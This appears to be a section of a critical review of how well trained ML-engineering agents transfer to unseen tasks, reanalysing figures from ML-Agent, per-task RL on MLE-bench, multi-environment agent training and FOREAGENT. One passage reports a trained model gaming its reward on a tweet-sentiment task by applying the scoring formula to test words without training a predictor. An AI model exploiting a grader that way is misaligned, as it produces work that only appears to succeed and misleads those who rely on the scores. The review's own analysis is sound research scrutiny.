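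| Detecting insults | 0.51 | 1.74 | 1.23 |
| Scoring essays | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 15.91 | 14.36 |
| Median | 0.87 | 1.84 | 4.98 |

ML-Agent's mean improvement over the ten unseen tasks matches the reported 15.9%, but the whale and document tasks contribute 79% of the total (125.3 of 159.1 points). The mean over the other eight tasks is 4.2%, and the median over all ten is 1.8%.

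The average also gives little weight to tasks on which human scores lie close together. *MLZero* (2025) lists a median human accuracy of 0.9534 in the Tabular Playground competition and a threshold of 0.9566 for all three medals, only 0.34% higher. For the scanned documents, moving from the median to bronze required cutting error by 38%. ML-Agent's 0.20% improvement on the tabular task is more than half the gap between the median and a medal, but it adds just 0.02 points to the ten-task average.

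ML-Agent beat the baseline on all ten unseen tasks, so in this respect the results are better than the median suggests. If training made no difference and each task were a coin flip, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

Training fairly clearly helped on new tasks of this sort, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. If the ten tasks are treated as a sample of similar ones, the mean transfer gain of 14.4 points has a standard error of 7.0, which gives a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 30. Even that interval is rough, because two of the values are so far from the rest. With ten other tasks, the average could easily have been half or twice as large.

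### Finding the same fix more often

ML-Agent may have learned to make large improvements more often, judging by the spread between attempts on the whale task. The baseline improved by 12.25% on average, with a spread of 31.63 across its eight attempts. If that spread is a standard deviation, one attempt at about +90% and seven at about +1% would produce almost exactly these figures. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 33.4% with a spread of 46.0 in the same scaffold, which would fit a similar jump in three of its eight attempts. ML-Agent's average of 72.9% and spread of 24.4 suggest a large improvement in most attempts.

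So there was probably one big improvement to find, and the untrained model could already find it occasionally. Training made the model find it much more often, which is valuable but not the same as giving it a new ability.

On the scanned documents, the baseline swung between large gains and large losses, while ML-Agent's improvement was fairly steady at around 52%. The starting script trains a neural network for only five epochs, or passes through the data, so longer training is an obvious change to try. In one attempt that Liu and colleagues describe, ML-Agent increased the epochs to ten, switched the optimiser and reached an error of 0.0838 on the validation images. It then cut the learning rate to a tenth, but the error rose to 0.2621 and it restored the old rate.

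None of this requires knowledge of scanned documents. Changing one setting, checking the score and undoing the change if it failed works for almost any training script, which may be why nine tasks were enough to learn it. But the error of 0.0838 is still worse than the median human entry's 0.0733 and nearly twice the bronze threshold of 0.0452, although the human scores come from different images.

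### Which stage of training produced the transfer

Supervised fine-tuning alone improved performance on the unseen tasks by nearly 0%, no better than the instruction-tuned baseline's 1.6%. Reinforcement learning produced the gain, but only when it started from the fine-tuned model.

When the team instead applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same nine tasks, the model's score rose from about 1% to 13% on seen tasks but fell from about 1.6% to −12% on unseen ones. Testing only on the seen tasks would have missed this decline.

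The losses may be concentrated in a few tasks, however. When the metric is an error, a score can improve by at most 100% but can worsen by any amount. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −84% on the leaf task in the AIDE scaffold, which alone would lower a ten-task average by 8.4 points.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's better transfer to its varied and correctly formatted actions. Fine-tuning on varied ideas taught the model both variety and correct formatting, so their effects are hard to separate. A control model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary GPT-4o-mini trajectories, without the added ideas, would show how much the variety matters.

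Training on whole attempts instead of single steps gave 10.7% on seen tasks and 2.9% on unseen ones. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and received 39 updates. Whole-attempt training took far more computing time per update, so with equal computing time the difference between the two would be larger. But whole-attempt training was still improving slowly and might have caught up if run for much longer. The comparison is good evidence that single-step training is efficient, but weaker evidence that what it teaches is inherently more general.

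The reward mattered too. Without its task-specific design, the averages were 9.8% on seen tasks and −1.7% on unseen ones. In separate tests, replacing the scaled score with a success-or-failure signal lowered the result on the tabular task from 0.2% to −25%, and dropping the penalty for badly formatted actions left a gain of only 2.8% on the whale task.

A third variant dropped the neutral 0.5 for resource failures such as running out of memory. The paper describes the impact as minimal because such failures are rare. Yet the gain on the whale task fell from 72.9% to 28.1%, and on CIFAR-10 from 33.8% to 13.6%. If the failures are rare, much of this difference must come from chance variation between training runs. Another run of the full method might then also have scored far lower on the whale task. A fall to 28.1% would take 4.5 points off the unseen average, more than the eight tasks other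 than whales and documents contribute to it combined.

Finally, the team trained a version that chose actions without first writing out a reflection, a plan and a fact check. On the nine unseen tasks with results for both versions (all but the whale task), the average was 4.1% without the written reasoning and 9.6% with it.

### From zero to nine training tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the value of more tasks most directly by using 0, 3, 6 or 9 of them for reinforcement learning. The average improvement on the unseen tasks was about 0%, 3%, 6% and 16%, respectively. They conclude that a wider range of tasks makes the agent generalise better, and suggest that the method could scale to many more.

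However, all four models, including the one with "0 tasks", had already been through supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from all nine tasks. The experiment therefore tests the effect of also using more of these familiar tasks for reinforcement learning. It doesn't compare an agent that has seen only three tasks with one that has seen nine, which would require repeating the fine-tuning on fewer tasks as well.

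The jump at the end is also suspect. The first six training tasks added about 6 points to the unseen average, and the last three added about 10. In the final model, the whale task accounts for 7.3 points of that average and the scanned documents for 5.2, so a breakthrough on these two could explain the whole jump. The jump may also depend on which three tasks were added last. Repeated training runs on several random sets of three and six tasks would show whether the number of tasks matters or only which ones are used. It is encouraging that the four averages rise with the number of training tasks, but they can't support a forecast for 50 or 100 tasks.

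### Audio, time series and medical images

The five additional tasks better test how ML-Agent performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on. They cover retinal images, fashion recommendations, stock prices, recordings of whale calls and the conversion of written English into its spoken form. ML-Agent's average improvement on them was 1.9%, compared with −1.5% for the baseline. It again did better than the baseline on every task, bringing the total to fifteen out of fifteen.

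Most of the 1.9% comes from one task, fashion recommendations, where the gain was 8.5%. The percentages reported for that task are all whole multiples of 1/94, which suggests that the score rose from 0.0094 to 0.0102 on a metric that goes up to 1. ML-Agent's improvements were 0.1% on stock prices and 0.7% on whale calls.

The retinal images, from a competition on detecting a cause of blindness, are the only medical task. All five models tested on it made the starting script worse on average. ML-Agent made it 0.05% worse, compared with 1.1% for the baseline and 3.3% for GPT-5. ML-Agent led on this task by doing less damage, which fits a reward that penalises harmful edits. The result doesn't indicate that training on tasks about cats, cactuses and house prices taught the model anything about reading medical images.

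### The comparison with GPT-5

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues say that ML-Agent performs comparably to agents using much larger commercial models such as GPT-5. Their summary for general readers in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious, saying that ML-Agent "approaches" the leading commercial systems. The difference in wording matters, as averages of their task scores (in percent) show.

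| Model and scaffold | Mean, 3 seen tasks | Mean, 10 unseen tasks | Median, 10 unseen tasks | Mean, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Agent | 18.0 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, ML-Master | 34.6 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5, MLAB | 28.8 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5, AIDE | 35.8 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5, ML-Master | 34.8 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 19.1 |

("Seen" and "unseen" refer to ML-Agent's training; the other models had no special training on any of the 13.)

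Over all 13 tasks, ML-Agent is behind GPT-5 in every scaffold. Oddly, most of the gap comes from the three of these tasks that ML-Agent was trained on, above all CIFAR-10, where its improvement is 34% and GPT-5's is between 61% and 77%. On the ten unseen tasks, their means are close enough to call the two "comparable". But GPT-5 has a much higher median, and it beats ML-Agent on seven of the ten tasks in MLAB and on six in each of the other scaffolds.

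A few very bad attempts also pull down GPT-5's mean. In MLAB, its average on the leaf task is −45.6%, with a spread of 117. Without that task, GPT-5's mean improvement would be 21.7% and ML-Agent's 16.1%. Whether to exclude the leaf task depends on how the agent will be used. Rare but very bad results matter to someone who runs an agent once and accepts the result, so ML-Agent's caution is an advantage in that case. GPT-5 would be better for someone who can check the score and go back to the starting script.

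ML-Agent's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is more secure. On the unseen tasks, DeepSeek-R1 averages between 5.1% and 6.7% depending on the scaffold, and its median is below ML-Agent's in all three scaffolds. This is impressive because ML-Agent has about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, though it does have help from a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

ML-Agent is also cheaper to run. An attempt costs less than a cent, while one with GPT-5 in MLAB costs over 20 times as much. The team estimates that the savings compared with GPT-5 would pay for the training after roughly 1,600 to 3,900 attempts, depending on the scaffold.

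All agents had the same time limit and could make the same number of code changes. These equal limits make the comparison fair in one sense, but they suit an agent trained to make quick, safe edits more than they suit AIDE's long searches. Agents can do much better on these tasks with more time. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents an agent for long-running research, reports medals on at least four of the ten tasks. The agent first reached a medal after 25 minutes on the Tabular Playground, about four hours on whales and patents, and more than 23 hours on icebergs.

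## Training on one task at a time, and trained agents in new environments

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model than ML-Agent, on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks. The copies scored an average of 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold, but the researchers tested each copy only on the task it was trained on. The result shows that a small model can specialise, but it is not evidence for or against transfer.

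The paper is fairly clear that it trained on one task at a time. It describes training the model "for each task" until the reward stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. The preprint of the same title, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), listed "investigating generalization to new tasks" as future research. The final version drops that sentence without adding such an experiment. It does predict that the findings will hold for more tasks with a better base model, but this means that the method should work if repeated on another task, not that a model already trained on one task would work on another.

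### Giving slow programs a fair chance

In each attempt, the model writes a short plan and one program. Half of the time, it starts from an earlier solution and its printed output. This approach improved scores by 8% on average.

Many programs run in parallel, and training updates the model once enough of them have finished. This favours fast programs. In a period of length $T$, the number of finished runs of program $x$ is roughly

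$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where $\pi(x \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes $x$ for input $s$, and $\Delta t_x$ is the program's running time. If two programs are equally likely but one takes 10 seconds and the other 100, the fast one gets ten times as many updates. On the free-pizza task, ordinary training settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65.

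Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each update by the running time:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better program $a$ did than the model's usual attempt. Fast programs still finish more often, but each of their runs gets less weight, so the two effects cancel. The weighted update points in the same direction as the true gradient and can differ only in size. The best solutions improved by 3.85% on average. The correction can't help programs that hit the time limit before finishing.

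### Partial credit for unfinished programs

A 3-billion-parameter model often writes programs that crash, and a program that fails to load the data would normally get the same reward as one that fails while saving its predictions. To tell them apart, a frozen copy of the model inserts up to seven print statements into each program, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -10 + 0.1\,m & \text{no valid submission} \\ \text{task score} & \text{valid submission} \end{cases}$$

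where $m$ is the number of those lines that appear in the output. When lower scores are better, the sign is flipped.

If the model in training inserted the lines itself, it could learn to print them without doing the work. It could still write the lines into its own program, but all seven together earn only 0.7 points, while a valid submission usually earns at least 8 points more than a failed one. Training with partial credit improved the best solutions by 22% compared with ordinary training.

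Before this change, the model had found a shortcut on a task to pick out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. Its program applied the scoring formula to the words of each test tweet and trained no predictor. A trick like this depends on one metric and would be useless on most other tasks.

The reward also suits training on one task at a time. On a task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the untrained model's error was 11.48, and a valid submission with that error would get a lower reward than a crash. The model overcame this, but an agent trained on many tasks at once would probably need rewards on a common scale, as in ML-Agent.

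### What the 22% compares

The trained models beat Claude on eight of the eleven tasks for which Claude has a score. Claude has no score on the twelfth, detecting insults, because it never produced a valid submission. The trained models ranged from 72% better than Claude at classifying leaves to 35% worse at matching patent phrases. The average difference is 22% if the insults task counts as zero.

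Some of that lead comes from failed Claude runs. In the December 2021 Tabular Playground, Claude averaged 0.645 over three runs with a standard error of 0.315, which is consistent with two runs at 0.96 and one near zero. The trained model's 0.951 counts as a 47% improvement over that average, but it is probably worse than two of Claude's three runs.

The way the final scores were chosen matters more. Yang and colleagues report the best of 128 submissions from each trained model, scored by the same grader that supplied the reward, while AIDE chooses its submission without seeing the test score. With only eight submissions, the trained model's best score on the pizza task falls from 0.663 to 0.621, just below Claude's 0.627. The same kind of advantage led to the LoongFlow dispute. In addition, the untrained model could already produce a valid submission on each of the 12 tasks.

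Specialisation can still be what a user wants. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a 120-billion-parameter model on a single research problem for about $500. They want one excellent solution and have no further use for the trained model. One run produced a program for graphics processors that takes 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Choosing the best of thousands of attempts is less of a problem here because the measured speed is the goal itself, whereas a score on test rows only estimates how a predictor will do on new data.

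Yang and colleagues could have tested transfer by running each of the 12 trained models on the other 11 tasks, which would have given 132 measurements without further training. Habits such as loading files correctly might well carry over, while a good choice of features for pizza requests probably would not.

### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

Xi and colleagues ran this kind of test on agents outside data science. They used five simulated environments:

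- WebShop, where the agent searches for a product and buys it
- SearchQA, where it answers questions using a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items
- ALFWorld, where it does household chores
- BabyAI, where it moves through a grid of rooms and handles objects

One study trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, and averaged the scores over eight attempts per task.

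The agents generalised well from easy to hard tasks within an environment. Tasks were classed as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded at them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, that model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Across all five environments, training on easy tasks raised its score on hard tasks by an average of 39.7 points, almost 90% of the 45.0-point gain from training on hard tasks directly.

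### Unseen environments

Transfer between environments was much weaker, as the 7B model's scores show.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean gain, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
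| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in the environment used for training and by 3.4 points elsewhere. For the 3B model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. The 7B model improved in 15 of the 20 unseen combinations, so the transfer is probably real. However, over 60% of the total gain came from BabyAI, where the base model was already strongest. Average transfer was about zero to SearchQA and slightly negative to ALFWorld.

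Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with Llama-3.1-8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Training in one environment lowered the score in another in 16 of 18 comparisons. Part of this is forgetting, because the team first had to give the model some practice in WebShop, and for some runs also in ALFWorld and SciWorld. But in the runs with practice in all three, the score on Sokoban, which the model had not practised, also fell after training on each of the others.

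Adding irrelevant details to what the agent observed during training, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the damage. It improved the average score in other environments in all six set-ups, by between 6% and 43%. Even so, 14 of the 15 individual scores stayed below their level before the main training, so the distractions mostly prevented losses rather than creating transfer. Like ML-Agent's ablations, the experiments suggest that written reasoning helps performance on unseen tasks.

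### A second training environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. After training in the second environment, the model's score in the first fell by an average of only 2 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training in SearchQA.

However, training in the first environment didn't raise the model's final results in the second, though it may have made learning faster. Compared with those from training in the second environment alone, the results were higher in only 5 of the 20 pairs and 2.3 points lower on average, although the paper describes them as equal or better.

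Training in a second environment also didn't help much with the three that remained unseen. The average gain there was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The order of training sometimes mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, but left no unseen environment to test.

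This is a discouraging result for the idea that adding variety steadily improves transfer, although two environments are very few.

### Subject matter or interface?

Xi and colleagues blame both missing background knowledge and changes in the interface (the observations and actions available).

The clearest success came from training in SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The two tasks cover different subjects, trivia and shopping, but have similar interfaces. Both require the agent to write a search query and pick out the useful results. The untrained model often pasted the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details.

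In the worst failure, training in BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, and the team thinks the agent came to depend on the list. This is plausible, but the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. The 7B model also improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, don't list valid actions. Repeated training runs would show whether the drop was due to chance.

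The paper's explanation for why ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to is also incomplete. The explanation is that both environments reject any action that isn't in exactly the right form and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. But the paper lists TextCraft as equally strict, with equally sparse rewards, and training in each of the other four environments improved the 7B model's TextCraft score.

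Agents don't always transfer well between environments with similar interfaces. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, except that the agent handles laboratory equipment instead of household objects. Yet Liu, Guan and colleagues found that training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, a larger drop than training in WebShop or Sokoban caused. They suggest that training in environments with more information to process and longer plans preserves general skills better, but four environments are too few to establish this.

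None of these comparisons changes only the subject or only the interface. An experiment could separate their effects by first renaming the shop's actions and keeping everything else the same, then keeping the original actions and replacing the products with, say, medical records.

### How far this applies to data science

The exact numbers don't apply to Kaggle competitions, because none of these environments involves training a predictor. The contrast between familiar and new environments is more useful. Kaggle competitions share a format, so moving between them is in some ways like moving from easy to hard tasks in one environment, which would suggest fairly good transfer. But the 90% figure is probably too optimistic, because two competitions may need completely different data preparation and models, whereas WebShop tasks all use the same shop.

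Moving to another scaffold, or from competitions to reproducing published research, is closer to entering a new environment, so the weak transfer is a reason for caution. Data-science agents do have some advantages. Most scaffolds use Python, base models have seen a great deal of it, and its error messages are much more informative than "Nothing happens." The SandMLE experiments test a change of scaffold directly.

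The successful transfer from SearchQA to WebShop suggests that an agent's working habits could carry over to new fields such as ecology or medicine. It doesn't show that practising on other subjects can give an agent medical knowledge it lacks, since the base model presumably already knew enough about ordinary products to shop for them.

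## FOREAGENT: unseen tasks from ecology and medicine

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested their agent FOREAGENT on five scientific tasks, including two, one from ecology and one from medicine, that they hadn't used in their main experiments. They report an average improvement of 6% over the AIDE scaffold, a sixfold speed-up and "robust generalization on unseen tasks". However, most of the improvement comes from the ecology task, where the typical human entry was already almost perfect, and FOREAGENT did no better than AIDE on the medical task. The team also didn't train any part of FOREAGENT on the seen tasks, so the experiment can't show whether learning carries over to new ones.

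### Choosing between programs without running them

AIDE runs every program it writes, and a single run can take up to nine hours. To save time, FOREAGENT has a language model predict which programs are worth running. The model receives the task description, a report on the data and two complete programs. It writes out its reasoning, predicts which program will score better on the test set and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

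One pair of programs came from a competition to rate questions and answers on qualities such as helpfulness. The first program trained a deep neural network, and the second used LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. According to the data report, there were only about 5,500 examples. The model predicted that the network would overfit and correctly chose LightGBM, whereas human judges had preferred the network. The paper concludes that the model outperforms human intuition, but this is a single example.

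Language models are bad at reading raw tables of numbers, so the team prepared a "verified data report" for each task. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarise the data, a human checked the output to confirm that the script had run without errors, and GPT-5.1 turned the output into prose. For instance, if only 8.5% of the examples are positive, the report includes a warning that accuracy would be a misleading metric. The human check did not cover the conclusions GPT-5.1 drew from the output.

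To measure how good the predictions are, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,329 working programs that AIDE and another agent, AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. AutoMind consults a library of research papers and Kaggle forum posts, as Luo, Ou and colleagues explain in *AutoMind* (2026). Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates and limited how many programs used the most common methods, which left 895. They then paired programs for the same task and dropped near-ties, which gave 18,438 pairs. Eleven tasks supply 73% of the pairs, and two supply only three each.

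### How often the predictions are right

DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for a rule that favours the more complex program. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores gives 72.2%, which is below 100% because a validation score only estimates the test score.

The paper reports 61.5% accuracy with a spread of 0.2 points, but that spread covers only repeated runs on the same pairs. Accuracy varies much more between tasks, from 39% on the Tabular Playground to 76% on matching patent phrases among tasks with at least 100 pairs. Treating the 26 tasks as a sample of similar ones gives a standard error of about 2 points. DeepSeek is therefore clearly better than chance on average, although it did worse than chance on seven of the tasks.

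DeepSeek's accuracy was 66.9% on language tasks, 59.3% on vision tasks and 57.4% on other data-science tasks, such as those using tables or time series. One task, cleaning up scanned documents, raises the vision average considerably. The average on the seven vision classification tasks is only 56.5%. Both unseen tasks in the agent test are image classification, so 56.5% is probably the best available estimate of the predictor's accuracy on them.

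DeepSeek predicts better with the data report, but more than half of its advantage over guessing seems to come from general knowledge of which programs tend to work. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, it was right 56.7% of the time with just the task description and the two programs, and 61.3% with the data report as well. Replacing the report with irrelevant context gave 56.8%.

When the model had to pick the best of five programs, its accuracy fell to 31.1%. Most of this fall is expected, because guessing would succeed 20% of the time with five programs and 50% with two. The paper calls the fall a "scalability defect", but relative to guessing, the model did better with five. Its full rankings correlated only weakly with the true order (0.22 to 0.25), whatever the number of programs.

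### Ten candidates, one run

FOREAGENT is built on AIDE and changes how AIDE improves an existing program. FOREAGENT writes ten candidate programs, and the predictor compares them in pairs. A comparison counts only if the predictor's confidence is at least 0.7, which is sensible because more confident predictions were right more often. FOREAGENT then runs the top candidate and uses its validation score to guide the next step.

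Even a weak predictor can be useful here. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, describe an idealised model in which the candidates' true quality and the predictor's scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. The accuracy on pairs is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

and choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates gives an expected gain over a random choice of

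$$\rho\,\sigma\,e_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.35$, and $e_{10} \approx 1.54$, so the gain is about 0.54 standard deviations. Running all ten candidates and choosing by validation score, which is right 72.2% of the time, would gain about 0.99. So in this model, the predictor provides just over half of the benefit of ten runs for the price of one.

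The real benefit is probably smaller. The ten candidates are often similar to each other, and the 61.5% comes from a corpus without near-ties.

Still, FOREAGENT's attempts to improve a program raised the test score 53.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for AIDE's. These averages cover 15 runs of each agent and are the best evidence that the predictor helps. But the paper doesn't break them down by task, so it's unclear whether the predictor helped on the unseen ones. The paper also has no control that writes ten candidates and runs one at random.

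### Results on five scientific tasks

The 15 runs were three on each of five MLE-bench tasks, with a 12-hour limit. Both agents used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write code. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants that each agent beat, with the spread between runs.

| Task | Field | Status | AIDE | FOREAGENT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation of mRNA vaccines | Biology | Seen | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
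| Telling icebergs from ships | Geoscience | Seen | 47.5 ± 16.1 | 53.1 ± 13.4 | +5.6 |
| Pressure in a ventilator | Physics | Seen | 30.8 ± 4.1 | 29.5 ± 5.6 | −1.3 |
| Identifying cacti | Ecology | Unseen | 69.8 ± 15.7 | 87.7 ± 0.0 | +17.9 |
| Detecting cancer in tissue images | Medicine | Unseen | 99.2 ± 0.0 | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean | | | 69.5 | 73.9 | +4.4 |

The reported 6% is a relative improvement, from 69.5 to 73.9, or 4.4 percentage points. The cactus task accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The average improvement on the other four tasks is 1.1 points, and the differences on icebergs and ventilators are well within the spread between runs. The cactus result is also uncertain, because AIDE's average over three runs on that task has a standard error of about 9 points, so the difference is only about two standard errors.

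When FOREAGENT ran the top two candidates at each step instead of one, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE's. The paper suggests that more runs expose the agent to more noise in the validation scores. That may be part of the reason, but the 9.7-point drop is more than twice the 4.4-point improvement over AIDE. If such a small change can have so large an effect, chance could easily explain the improvement.

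The sixfold speed-up refers to the time FOREAGENT needed to reach peak performance, averaged over the tasks. Such averages can depend heavily on one or two tasks. For example, the paper also reports that FOREAGENT explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE, but FOREAGENT explored 99.6 programs on average and AIDE 44.0, a ratio of 2.3. The figure of 3.2 is presumably an average of the ratios for individual tasks.

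Lee and colleagues ran FOREAGENT and AIDE on ten MLE-Dojo tasks with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found no speed-up. FOREAGENT averaged 69 minutes per task and AIDE averaged 53. FOREAGENT's mean score was also lower, at 0.527 compared with 0.600, though this mean combines metrics on different scales, including some where lower is better. Lee and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, most runs were far shorter than 12 hours, and they were promoting their own predictor. Their test doesn't refute the sixfold figure, but it suggests that the speed-up depends on the tasks and settings.

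### How much room the unseen tasks leave

FOREAGENT beat 60.9% of human entrants on the seen tasks and 93.5% on the unseen ones, a seen–unseen gap of −32.6 points. AIDE shows the same pattern, with 59.4% on the seen tasks and 84.5% on the unseen ones. The unseen tasks are easier to do well on, so FOREAGENT's negative gap is not evidence of extraordinary generalisation.

In the cactus task, the agent decides whether an aerial photograph shows a columnar cactus. The metric is AUC, which has a maximum of 1. According to *MLZero*, the median human entry scored 0.9991, and bronze, silver and gold all require 1.0000. AIDE's average of 69.8% is above the median. If its runs were all close to that average, the improvement of 17.9 points corresponds to an AUC gain of at most 0.0009.

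FOREAGENT probably couldn't have done better. Many human entrants had perfect scores, so even a perfect score wouldn't have beaten all of them. clist.by's *Standings Aerial Cactus Identification* (2019), a partial copy of the leaderboard, shows perfect scores down to at least 117th place out of at least 1,160. FOREAGENT beat 87.7% of entrants in each of its three runs, as a perfect score would if about one in eight entrants had one.

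Other agents have also achieved perfect scores. *ScienceFlow* reports one after about two hours, at a cost of $0.29. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) scored 1.0000 in 1.8 hours. Claude Code and Praxist both scored 1.0000 in the comparison by Li and colleagues. FOREAGENT's perfect score in every run is still an improvement on AIDE, whose results varied, but it is weak evidence of how FOREAGENT would do on a difficult problem in ecology.

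The cancer task leaves even less room for improvement on this scale. Both agents beat 99.2% of human entrants, so a better predictor could have added at most 0.8 percentage points. Reporting the AUC as well would have shown whether FOREAGENT's classifier was any better. On the vaccine task, both agents beat every human entrant, which left no room for improvement. Only the iceberg and ventilator tasks left plenty of room for both agents, and those are seen tasks.

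### A new field but a familiar kind of task

The distinction between seen and unseen tasks also means less here than it did for ML-Agent. The team gives the predictor instructions but never updates its weights, so it can't learn from the seen tasks. There was no training phase, although the appendix refers to tasks "seen during the training phase". The seen tasks are the 26 in the main experiments.

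The system's design, such as the wording of the prompts or the confidence threshold, could have become tailored to those 26 tasks. Testing the system on other tasks is a reasonable check for this, but success would mean that the design works more widely, not that an agent had learned something on one task and used it on another. DeepSeek's pretraining data may also have included material about both unseen competitions, since Luo and colleagues think the pretraining data of current models probably included MLE-bench's tasks.

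Ecology and medicine weren't really new fields either. The 26 tasks include grading eye disease from retinal photographs, identifying birds from recordings and finding diseased apple leaves. The paper classifies the ventilator task as physics, but the task is about helping patients breathe.

More importantly, both unseen tasks are of a very common kind: sorting images into two classes, as in the seen iceberg task. An agent can approach all three in much the same way, by fine-tuning a neural network trained on ordinary photographs on the labelled images. It doesn't need to know what a tumour looks like, because experts have already labelled the images. The code for identifying cacti is closer to the code for the iceberg task than to the code for the other seen tasks, which involve predicting values along an RNA sequence and pressure over time.

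A new field would be a harder test if the agent had to supply the expert knowledge itself, such as which clinical measurements to combine. A new kind of task can be hard even in a familiar field. An agent that classifies tissue images well might still struggle to outline each tumour, which requires a different output, type of model and metric.

The predictor's results on the corpus also suggest that a task's field is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepSeek was right on 67.0% of pairs for the ventilator task but only 51.8% for the retinal photographs, though both are medical. GPT-5.1 did even worse on the retinal photographs, at 48.2%. These results are a bad sign for the cancer task, because retinal photographs are the closest thing in the corpus to medical tissue images.

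Zheng and colleagues could have tested the predictor directly on the unseen tasks. AIDE and FOREAGENT ran many programs for the cactus and cancer tasks, and testing the predictor on pairs of these programs would have shown how often it chose the better one. For these tasks, the paper shows how the share of human entrants beaten and the number of programs explored grew over the 12 hours, but not the predictor's accuracy. Two image tasks with so little room for improvement can't represent ecology and medicine, which the AGENT4SCI experiments cover much more widely.

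### A predictor trained on earlier runs

Lee and colleagues did train a predictor on this corpus, so "seen" has its usual meaning in their work. Their model, ForeCritic, has 9 billion parameters and outputs the probability that each program in a pair will win, without writing out its reasoning. Training on 5,000 pairs raised its accuracy on 12,438 other pairs from 54.5% to 79.4%.

This is better than the 72.2% from validation scores, which Zheng and colleagues had described as a ceiling for prediction without running the programs. That ceiling doesn't apply to ForeCritic because it learned from the test results of other programs for the same tasks. For example, it could learn that a certain type of model usually wins on a certain dataset.

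ForeCritic's 79.4% accuracy doesn't measure transfer to new tasks, because all 26 tasks appeared in training. In about half of the test pairs, the model had already seen both programs in other pairs. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing transfer, because nine of the ten MLE-Dojo tasks it used are outside the corpus. On 91 pairs of programs from these tasks, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning switched off. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 91 pairs come from only 48 programs. But ForeCritic's accuracy is well above chance, and replacing FOREAGENT's original predictor with it cut the average time on these tasks from 69 minutes to 15.

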